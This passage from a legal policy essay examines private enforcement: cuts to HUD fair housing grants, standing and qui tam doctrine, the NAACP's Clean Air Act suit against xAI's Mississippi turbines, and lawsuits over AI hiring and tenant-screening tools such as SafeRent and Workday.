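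The centre has sued HUD twice over its funding since 2025, which is consistent with the formula because it had little left to lose by suing either time. HUD had already cancelled the grants when the centre sued in March 2025, and in July 2026 the centre's grant was about to end and the new terms shut it out.

### Layoffs, closures and complaint numbers

The best-documented loss is at the Southwest Fair Housing Council in Arizona, whose three-year grant ran out in June 2025, when HUD was not accepting applications for another. *Trump's War on Fair Housing* (Covert 2026) reports that the council's director, Jay Young, laid off four of its eight staff, and that the rest answered callers more slowly and could do less for them. The groups won their lawsuit, and the 2025 court order eventually led to new grants, which arrived in April 2026, ten months after the council's old one ran out. Young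 then hired three people, only one of whom had worked there before. In late August the council was still not back to its earlier level.

The evidence on closures is much thinner. The alliance's 2025 report says several groups have closed because of the disruption but doesn't name them. The alliance's complaint says more than twenty groups had gaps in their funding by July 2026. The alliance had set up the Fair Housing Council of Metropolitan Memphis, as one of HUD's notices required. The council discussed closing and laying off everyone when it learned it wouldn't qualify for the 2025 money. The predictions of layoffs in Massachusetts and Memphis are plausible, but they come from sworn statements by people asking for a court order.

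The complaint totals so far show little about the effect of the cuts. Private groups reported 1,832 fewer complaints in 2024 than in 2023, a 7 percent drop, but those complaints came in before the first cancellation. The alliance began collecting the 2024 figures in April 2025, after HUD had sent its letters, and by then several groups could no longer submit theirs. It heard from 82 groups, down from 86. If the four missing groups were of average size, they would account for about 1,200 of the 1,832-complaint drop.

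A real fall in complaints caused by the cuts would first appear in the 2025 figures, which will also be hard to interpret. The alliance warns that complaints may drop because nobody is left to take them. Official figures would then show less housing discrimination even as enforcement got worse. A better measure would compare complaints over time in places that lost their group with those in similar places that kept one. Any increase in complaints to HUD and the state agencies in the places that lost a group would show how many people found another way to complain.

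### Whether groups went easy on HUD

The dependence formula predicts that funded groups will avoid cases that could anger HUD. There is no good evidence that they did so before 2025, and some evidence that they didn't. In 2018 the alliance and two Texas groups sued HUD for suspending a rule that made cities plan how to reduce segregation, but lost. In 2020 the Massachusetts centre and the charity Housing Works sued over a HUD rule that would have made disparate impact claims much harder to win, and a federal judge blocked the rule. The centre had relied on HUD's enforcement grants for decades and kept receiving them afterwards.

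One explanation is that the risk was low. Panels scored applications against published criteria, and groups with good ratings could expect another grant, so a lawsuit was unlikely to hurt them much. Other groups may still have been cautious, since the two well-known suits involve the national alliance and an unusually litigious centre. A group with three employees and 90 percent of its budget from HUD may have behaved differently.

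The 2026 terms would have changed the incentives for every group, because HUD could use news reports to judge an applicant's risk, and a lawsuit against HUD is likely to appear in them. Groups might respond by dropping work that HUD now disapproves of, such as disparate impact cases or testing for discrimination against transgender renters, long before anyone lost a grant. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, but researchers could look for signs by comparing HUD-funded groups with others that take no federal money. If the funded groups brought fewer cases of the kinds HUD disapproves of after July 2026, and the others didn't, the terms would be the likely reason.

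### When Congress told legal aid lawyers which cases to avoid

Congress set explicit limits on funded lawyers in another American programme. The Legal Services Corporation, created in 1974, pays local offices to represent poor people in civil cases. Those offices sued landlords, employers, and state and federal agencies, often in class actions on behalf of thousands of people. In 1996 Congress cut the corporation's funding from $400 million to $278 million and barred offices that took the money from bringing class actions, lobbying, representing prisoners or many immigrants, or collecting legal fees from the losing side. The limits covered nearly everything an office did, including work paid for with private donations.

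In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a restriction on federally funded legal aid lawyers. Congress had let these lawyers help a client claim welfare benefits but had forbidden them to argue that the welfare law itself was invalid. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that this distorted the work of lawyers and courts, since a judge might never hear a serious objection to the law. He reasoned that the government may control its own message, but a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that Congress had silenced nobody, because refusing to fund an argument doesn't ban it.

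The ruling left most of the other limits in place. Congress dropped the one on legal fees in 2009, but the ban on class actions still applies. Congress can therefore stop the lawyers it pays from using whole types of lawsuit, including the type most useful against systems that treat thousands of people the same way, such as hiring or tenant-screening software. Many lawyers got round the limits by splitting their organisations. In Washington State, for example, the Northwest Justice Project takes federal money and accepts the limits, while Columbia Legal Services takes no federal money and is not bound by them.

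The plaintiffs think HUD's 2026 terms, like the 1996 limits, would apply to all of a group's work and not only to the part HUD pays for. But the 2026 terms are vague. A legal aid lawyer knows that class actions are banned and can send a client elsewhere. A fair housing group that must not promote "gender ideology" has to guess which cases that covers, and a cautious group will give up more work than the rule requires. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may not make organisations adopt its views as a condition of a grant. The required essays come close to violating that rule, but Joun didn't need to decide whether they did.

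### Europe's argument over grants to campaign groups

In Europe, critics make the opposite complaint, that the funder is buying activists. The European Commission gives environmental groups about €15 million a year for their running costs through its LIFE programme. Some recipients lobby the European Parliament, report governments that break EU environmental law, and sue companies or the Commission. The groups draft yearly work plans, which become part of their grant agreements.

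From late 2024, conservative members of the Parliament accused the Commission of paying these groups to lobby them for its own climate laws. In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some of the work plans had included undue lobbying. It had already issued guidance in 2024 against writing such activities into grant agreements. The groups said they had chosen the activities themselves and the Commission had only accepted the plans. The same month, the EU's auditors reported that public information about grants to non-governmental organisations was incomplete, which made both sides' accounts hard to check.

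The dispute soon extended to enforcement. In June 2025 the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported that the environmental law group ClientEarth had received €350,000 under a plan that included legal action against German coal plants. The Commission denied that it had made secret deals or told groups what to do. If the Commission picked the targets, companies would have good reason to object that it was suing them through ClientEarth. But if ClientEarth picked them and listed them in its application, the plan shows only that the Commission knew how its money would be used.

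The fair housing programme has avoided most of this suspicion, partly because Congress wrote into the statute that HUD should pay private groups to investigate and enforce. European campaigners have no such clause for their lobbying. The 2026 notices would have weakened HUD's position by asking applicants to show how their work fitted HUD's current investigations. A landlord or city sued by a group chosen on those terms could make the same complaint as the German coal companies, with stronger grounds.

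## Court rulings on who may sue and whether the government can stop them

The fair housing groups could sue HUD because they stood to lose their own grants. Federal courts turn away plaintiffs whom a violation hasn't injured, and an outsider who wants a company to obey a safety rule often has no such injury. Plaintiffs who have been injured may now face government attempts to end their suits. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal judge to throw out a pollution suit against xAI, arguing that the government can end a private suit it disapproves of.

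### Breaches that have injured nobody yet

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that winning would probably remedy it. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't waive this test. Plaintiffs also have to keep arguing their injury on appeal. In a February case, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found no injury after the plaintiffs dropped their claim of financial loss.

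The leading case on who may sue is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act lets any person sue over a violation, and an environmental group used it to challenge a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened rare animals, and said they meant to go back. The Supreme Court held that a plan to return some day was too vague to give them the right to sue, and that Congress can't turn the public's general interest in lawful government into such a right.

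*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows more clearly what injury is enough to sue. A waste treatment plant in South Carolina had broken the mercury limit in its permit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs need to show injury to themselves, not to the environment. People who lived nearby could sue because they had stopped swimming and fishing there out of a reasonable fear of the pollution. The company objected that penalties paid to the Treasury do nothing for the neighbours. The Court answered that penalties help them by discouraging further violations.

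Suppose Congress copied California's SB 53 and added a citizen suit, and a developer then released a model without running the biological weapons test that its safety framework promised. Members of a safety group might have good reason to be afraid. But the neighbours in South Carolina had stopped using a particular river because the plant was discharging mercury into it, and the safety group's members can't name anything similar. Someone hurt in an attack that the test would have prevented could sue, but only after the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

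*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made such cases harder still. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let only those people claim damages over the false flags. The files of the other 6,332 had stayed inside the company, and the Court didn't consider the risk of disclosure an injury. A skipped safety test is similar, because it may expose people to a risk without yet harming them.

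The Supreme Court has said that people at risk of harm can ask for an order to prevent it if the risk is imminent and substantial. Proving such a risk usually takes numbers. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying chemical. The rule would give about one person in 200,000 skin cancer, and the group had almost 500,000 members, so two to four of them would probably develop it. Three years later the Supreme Court refused to assume that a group with 700,000 members must include someone affected by the policy it was challenging, and groups now normally have to name an affected member. In an AI case, nobody can say how much one skipped test adds to a named person's chance of dying in an AI-assisted attack.

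Rules that require developers to publish information might be easier to enforce, but not everyone could sue over a violation. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters go to court after the election regulator declined to make a lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. A researcher could make a similar claim against a developer that published no safety report. But in 2020 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a worker could not sue in federal court merely because a vending machine company hadn't published its policy on storing fingerprints, since the company owed that duty to the public in general. A researcher who needed the missing report for paid work would have a better chance than a curious citizen.

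### Testers and the groups that send them

Fairness rules are easier to enforce in federal court because discrimination has identifiable victims, and sometimes a tester can be one of them. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord near Richmond, Virginia told a Black tester that it had no apartments and told a white tester that it did. The Black tester never meant to rent, but the Supreme Court let her sue, since the Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to lie to anyone about vacancies because of race. The white tester was told the truth and couldn't sue on that basis.

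A leasing chatbot that gave a Black tester the same false answer would injure the tester in the same way. Testers who send matched résumés to employers have a weaker case for being allowed to sue, because a fictitious applicant can't be injured and job discrimination law contains no equivalent right to a truthful answer. The federal appeals court in Chicago did let two real testers sue an employer in 2000. The Supreme Court could have reconsidered whether testers can sue in 2023, when it heard the case of a disabled woman who had sued hundreds of hotels because their websites didn't describe their accessible rooms, but it dismissed the case as moot.

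The Court in *Havens* also let the fair housing group sue, because the landlord's lies interfered with its work of helping people find homes. Many groups took this to mean that they could sue whenever a violation forced them to spend time and money. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court rejected that reading. Medical groups opposed to abortion had challenged the drug regulator's looser rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, and argued that they could sue partly because of what they had spent on studying and opposing those rules. The justices ruled unanimously that a group doesn't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a policy. They called *Havens* an unusual case and compared the fair housing group to a shop that receives defective goods from a manufacturer.

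A group that monitors AI companies therefore can't count the cost of monitoring them as its injury. A group that runs a free service telling schools which tests each model has passed might have a stronger claim if a developer gave it false results, because those results would damage the service itself. Fair housing groups that counsel tenants still resemble the plaintiff in *Havens*, but they now need to show how a landlord's conduct damaged that counselling, and showing what they spent on testing may not be enough.

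### State courts and their looser rules

State courts don't have to follow the federal test for who may sue. In 2021 North Carolina's Supreme Court let a suit proceed over a television advertisement that lacked a disclosure required by state law. The candidate the advertisement attacked had won the election and could hardly show that it had harmed him, but the court ruled that the statute gave candidates the right to sue and that the state constitution requires nothing more. California's Proposition 65 lets anyone sue in the public interest over a missing warning about toxic chemicals.

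State legislators or voters can also tighten the rules on who may sue. California's unfair competition law once let any person sue a business over any unlawful practice. Lawyers used it to get settlements from small firms that had harmed none of their clients, and in 2004 voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property.

If California or New York legislators wanted outsiders to enforce their frontier AI laws, they could avoid most of the standing problem by sending the cases to state court. A developer could try to move such a case to federal court, but the judge would have to send it back if the plaintiff lacked standing there. This already happens with the Illinois biometric privacy law. The worker in the vending machine case could still pursue the claim about the unpublished policy in an Illinois court.

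### Suing over the government's injury

The relators who bring qui tam suits have no injury of their own either. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state environmental agency of billing the federal government for hours its staff hadn't worked. The Supreme Court held that he had standing because the fraud had injured the government and Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim, much as a lender can sell a debt to someone who then collects it. The Court said the prospect of a reward wasn't enough, just as a bet on a lawsuit doesn't give the bettor standing.

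The relator lost anyway, because the Court also held that relators can't sue a state under the False Claims Act. Relators could therefore sue a private contractor that misreported AI tests done with a federal grant, but not a state agency that did the same.

The Court described the government's injury as including both the violation of its laws and the money it lost. *Lujan* distinguished the unusual case in which Congress offers a cash bounty to a private plaintiff who sues for the government's benefit. Congress could therefore probably enforce a federal AI safety law by letting a relator sue over a skipped test and keep a share of the penalty, even if the test involved no federal contract and skipping it hurt nobody. A citizen suit without a bounty would fail in the same situation. However, the relator would plainly be suing on the government's behalf, which strengthens the government's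 claim to control the suit.

### When the Justice Department ends a qui tam suit

In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled on the limits of the government's power to dismiss a qui tam suit. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had accused a consulting company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join the suit, and Polansky carried on alone. Seven years after the suit began, the department asked the judge to dismiss it, saying that meeting the demands for its documents would cost more than the case was likely to bring in.

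The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the Justice Department can seek to dismiss a whistleblower's suit at any stage, provided it first joins the case. Polansky was entitled to a hearing, but judges must grant a reasonable request to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases. This is a serious weakness for someone suing an AI supplier that the administration wants to protect, because officials who declined to join a case can do so years later and have it dismissed.

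Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the department gives up the power to dismiss a case when it declines the case at the outset. He also wrote that there were substantial arguments that qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority on the dismissal but said the Court should consider the Article II question in a suitable case.

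In September 2024 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a whistleblower suit on constitutional grounds. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, had sued medical practices and insurers, alleging that they made Medicare patients look sicker than they were to increase their own payments. The Justice Department had declined to join. Mizelle reasoned that a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf, uses so much of the government's power that the relator counts as an officer of the United States. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, but in her view Zafirov had appointed herself by filing a complaint.

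The federal appeals court in Atlanta reversed this ruling on September 1, 2026, but it decided only the Appointments Clause question. It left open whether qui tam suits interfere with the president's executive power or duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which are closer to the questions Thomas raised. Janssen, the drug company facing a judgment of about $1.6 billion, has challenged the constitutionality of qui tam suits in its appeal to the Third Circuit in Philadelphia. If any appeals court accepted such a challenge, the Supreme Court would probably have to settle it, and most of the enforcement statistics for the False Claims Act would no longer be a reliable guide to future enforcement.

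For now the Justice Department defends qui tam suits. In March 2026 it filed a brief supporting them in the Fifth Circuit, where an earlier decision had upheld them because they date back to the country's founding and the government keeps control over them. Three months later the department told a court in the same circuit that citizen suits have neither that history nor that government control.

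### The NAACP's suit against xAI

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee gets its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company began running 18 of them in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to a Mississippi Today report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). A power plant normally needs an air pollution permit before anyone builds it. xAI has none for these turbines, because Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that it didn't need one. The regulator called the turbines mobile, since each sat on a trailer, and temporary, since each would stay for less than a year.

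The NAACP disagrees. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, one of the two legal organisations representing the NAACP, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Neighbours who breathe the exhaust are in much the same position as the people living near the river in South Carolina, which is why this air pollution suit can be brought against an AI company when a suit over a skipped safety test could not.

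After sending the required notice, the NAACP sued in April over 27 turbines. It wants the court to stop xAI from running them until they have permits and pollution controls. It also seeks penalties, payable to the Treasury, of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One year-long violation could cost xAI at most $45 million, so the threat of losing the turbines' power probably matters far more to the company.

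| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 14, 2026 | The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sue xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech |
| May 6 | The NAACP asks for an order stopping the turbines while the case goes on |
| June 15 | The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it; xAI files its own motion to dismiss |
| August | Judge Debra Brown says in a conference call that she intends to refuse the department's request; the department appeals |
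| October 19 | Brown lets the government join the case but refuses to let it end the NAACP's suit |
| October 23 | The department files a claim against the NAACP inside the same case |
| October 30 | Brown rejects xAI's motion to dismiss |

*Quick Takes*, from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), describes the June motion as a departure from the government's past positions. Officials had previously joined citizen suits to take them over or to comment on a proposed settlement. Tom Mariani, a former head of environmental enforcement at the department, said in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* (Wittenberg, 2026), "This is the government saying we can intervene for the purpose of not prosecuting."

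### The case for executive control

The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the government can join the case against xAI as a plaintiff and drop all of it, including the NAACP's part. The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, and whoever joins gets the rights of an ordinary party. A plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint, and xAI hadn't yet done so.

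The department cited the limits on citizen suits as evidence that Congress intended this. Plaintiffs must send the government a copy of every complaint and give it time to review settlements, which makes sense if officials are the main enforcers and citizens only fill gaps. The department also relied on a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*. The Court warned in that case that if a regulator chose not to seek penalties from a polluter, a citizen suit for the same penalties would undercut the regulator's judgment. In the Court's example, though, the regulator gave up the penalties because the polluter agreed to install expensive equipment, and the department described no such bargain with xAI.

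The constitutional argument is stronger. Article II requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and deciding which violations to leave alone is part of that job. A fine that goes only to the Treasury punishes an offender on the nation's behalf, and the Supreme Court has called that a characteristic power of the executive. If a private group can demand such a fine against the president's wishes, no elected official is responsible for the decision. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in his *Laidlaw* dissent that such a plaintiff becomes a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

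The department conceded that people can sue under the civil rights and antitrust laws, because those plaintiffs recover their own losses. Under its theory, a rejected applicant could still sue over a biased hiring tool, but a federal AI safety law that let citizens sue, as the Clean Air Act does, would be at risk.

The department cited national security as its reason for wanting to end the case. A Defense Department official declared that xAI's model Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and was one of only four advanced commercial models suitable for national security work. Mississippi's governor warned of damage to the state's economy. The department also argued that judges may not review its reasons. If that is right, the government could block a citizen suit against any of the four suppliers for the same reason, or without a convincing one. Coleman (2026),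 in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, sees the motion as part of an aggressive new strategy to protect electricity production for data centres.

### The case that Congress gave citizens the right

The Clean Air Act lets officials block a citizen suit only by diligently prosecuting their own case, and EPA has brought none against xAI. In *Laidlaw*, the polluter had invited the state to sue it, and its lawyers had drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The trial judge held that this wasn't diligent prosecution and let the citizens' case proceed. If officials could block a suit by doing nothing, a polluter would not need to arrange a state case like this one.

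*Polansky* doesn't help the government much here, because the Clean Air Act, unlike the False Claims Act, doesn't spell out a power to dismiss. The NAACP made this point in its reply to the motion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. It also argued that the Clean Air Act gives the right to join a case to the head of EPA, not the Justice Department. EPA told reporters in June that it wasn't a party, but its administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the motion in July, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*.

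Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises companies, draws a distinction that seems right between leaving a violation unpunished and deciding that no permit was ever necessary. Neither EPA nor Mississippi made xAI apply for a permit, so the government is asking for deference to an informal reading of the rules by calling it an enforcement choice. That reading fits badly with EPA's own rulemaking, which said in January 2026 that a turbine on a trailer may still be stationary. The turbines in Southaven weigh more than 200,000 pounds each.

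Judge Brown accepted most of this. She wrote in her October 19 order that Congress meant citizens to sue when regulators decline to, and she called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). In 1990 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let EPA take over a citizen's penalty claims and end them. Brown gave this little weight, saying it showed at most that some members thought EPA lacked the power. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that gives the government a veto (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

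On October 30 Brown ruled on xAI's own motion to dismiss, which argued that the NAACP lacked standing, that the turbines were exempt and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She held that the Act lets these plaintiffs bring these claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She also held that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's contrary view didn't bind the court, though she accepted that the regulator had given xAI fair notice of that view. The company can still contest the facts, and she has not decided whether it broke the law.

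Brown answered the constitutional objection by saying that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over their own injuries, and so "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). This reasoning depends on *Laidlaw*, because neighbours who seek a penalty paid to the Treasury are asking for something for themselves only if the penalty protects them by deterring the polluter. Otherwise they are punishing an offender for the public, and the department's theory becomes much harder to resist. The department said in its June motion that it thinks *Laidlaw* was wrong on this point and will argue so on appeal.

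### The next court

The government appealed from the August conference call, but the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, noting that Brown hadn't yet ruled. Brown later described the appeal as premature. In a brief supporting the appeal, xAI had told the court that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. Press reports up to early November describe no appeal from either October order.

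An order refusing to dismiss a case usually can't be appealed until the case is over. The claim that the department filed against the NAACP on October 23 may be a way around this. It asks Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". She had refused that request four days earlier, but a ruling on a formal claim could be easier to appeal. A decision on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines would also allow an early appeal, because either side can immediately appeal an order granting or refusing an injunction.

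The department has reason to want the Fifth Circuit to hear the case. When that court considered a Clean Air Act suit against ExxonMobil in December 2024, eight of its judges joined an opinion expressing concern about citizen suits usurping the executive's role. Seven others, in a separate opinion, saw no such problem, partly because the government supported that suit, as it does not here. Neither group was a majority of the full court. The Supreme Court has also moved towards stronger presidential control. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, links the xAI motion to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the justices struck down limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. But that case concerned government officials, and the NAACP is not part of the government.

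If the Justice Department won on the wording of the Clean Air Act alone, the ruling could also affect suits under the main water and hazardous waste laws, which have similar provisions. Congress could still bar the government from dismissing citizen suits under a future AI statute. If the courts accepted the department's constitutional argument, Congress could not do that. State legislatures could still protect private suits under their own AI laws, because the president's duty to execute federal law gives the department no say over who enforces a state's law in that state's courts. To stop those suits, federal officials would have to challenge the state law itself.

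## Case reports: private enforcement of AI rules so far

Lawmakers have left most new AI rules to a single public agency each, though they can let outsiders enforce them. Of these rules, New York City's Local Law 144 has been enforced the longest, since July 2023. It requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools and requires employers to tell candidates when they use one.

### Two complaints in two years

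In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, up to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These are unconfirmed because the department declined to investigate them all fully. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists weaknesses in the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting.

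The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The Comptroller's staff made twelve test calls to 311, the city's hotline, about hiring tools, and only three reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But two complaints are poor evidence of compliance if three-quarters of callers end up in the wrong place. Applicants also don't know they have anything to complain about when an employer skips the required notice. The department refused to study why so few people complain.

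The department had little capacity to do more. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had made of employers that had published audits. Outsiders had therefore done most of the work of finding these employers, and the department still missed nearly everything the Comptroller's staff noticed. Employers that had published no audits weren't in the sample.

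For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and for the large majority of employers they found neither. Those employers may be breaking the law, but they may also not use a tool the law covers, or may have sent their notices by email.

The definition of a covered tool makes it especially hard to tell which employers are breaking the law. Suppose a hiring decision is based 40 percent on a software score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on references. The law applies because the score counts for more than anything else. If the employer cuts the score to 30 percent and raises the interview to 40, the law no longer applies, though the software is the same. Outsiders can't see those weights. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that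 they can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit based on published figures could cost much more. Under a federal rule of thumb, regulators become suspicious when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of that of the group with the highest rate. Almost every ratio that the students found was above that line, but employers with worse figures may not have published them.

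In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Some employers had erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

Missing data can also change an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so women's rate is 84 percent of men's. If it also advanced 15 of another 50 women who didn't state their sex, the true rate for women would be 57 out of 150, or 38 percent. That is 76 percent of men's rate, below the four-fifths line, but the published audit would show 84 percent.

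The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement under the new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists hiring tools among the things to check. Enforcement may well improve, but job applicants had no legal way to force that improvement.

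### A tenant's case against SafeRent

In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, was about to move into a Massachusetts apartment when she learned by email that a "third-party service" had turned her down (Associated Press, 2024). The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords.

The score drew on credit history and on debts unrelated to rent, according to The Verge (2024). The law firm Cohen Milstein, which represented Louis, says the score ignored vouchers, although housing authorities pay an average of more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. A tenant with poor credit and a voucher could be a much lower risk than the score implied. Louis sued in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and state law, arguing that the scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

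Two nonprofits, Greater Boston Legal Services and the National Consumer Law Center, brought the class action with Cohen Milstein. Greater Boston Legal Services takes no money from the federal Legal Services Corporation, so the ban on class actions by the corporation's grantees didn't apply to it.

SafeRent argued that it couldn't be liable because landlords made the final decision. The Justice Department, then under President Biden, filed a statement supporting the tenants on this point, and the judge let those claims go ahead, according to Fortune (2024). Now that the federal government has retreated from disparate impact claims, a tenant would probably have to win that argument without the department's help.

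The evidence was unusually easy to get. Louis had a written refusal that mentioned a screening service, and she knew she had a voucher. The plaintiffs also didn't need the whole formula to explain what was wrong with it, because their case rested on one factor it left out.

In November 2024, about two and a half years after the suit began, a judge approved a $2.275 million settlement. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score for voucher holders, an outside expert whom the plaintiffs accept must validate it.

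SafeRent paid a modest sum, but the change to its product affects many landlords at once, as in the Harbor Group case. The company maintained that its scores were lawful, and because it settled, no court decided whether they discriminated. The agreement also lets SafeRent keep scoring applicants without vouchers, who may have similar complaints about how much the score weighs old debts.

### Job seekers against Workday

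Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and says he got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday sells the software and its customers do the hiring, so Mobley first had to show that the law covered vendors. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) backed him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed, finding it plausible that Workday's tools were "participating in the decision-making process".

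Mobley's suit continued even as the federal government pulled back from this kind of claim. The EEOC deleted its guidance on AI, and the April 2025 executive order made disparate impact cases a low priority, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs need little evidence at this stage, because the only result is a notice to people who might want to join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

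Age claims under federal law use a collective action, which people must opt in to. More than 15,000 had done so by the March 2026 deadline. The plaintiffs have since also asked for an ordinary class action, which includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Workday says the proposed classes, which also cover race, sex and disability, would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers.

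In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which are mostly about gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. The age group is limited to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and the company says there is no evidence of that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The data it handed over doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

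This last point is weaker than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. If the age gap were the same in both groups, that would count heavily against the plaintiffs. The applicants' ages are missing, which prevents that comparison, though an expert could perhaps estimate them from graduation dates on résumés.

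Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In mid-2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data, as Law360 reported. The ruling gives other vendors a reason to run such tests through their lawyers. New York City's published audits avoid that problem for race and sex, but they don't cover age.

Lin will hear Workday's two requests on March 9, 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminates, but she has allowed the case to continue at each stage, most recently in June 2026, when she refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). If she breaks up the group, its 15,000 members could still sue separately, but few would pay for an expert statistical analysis to contest a handful of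 rejections.

### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

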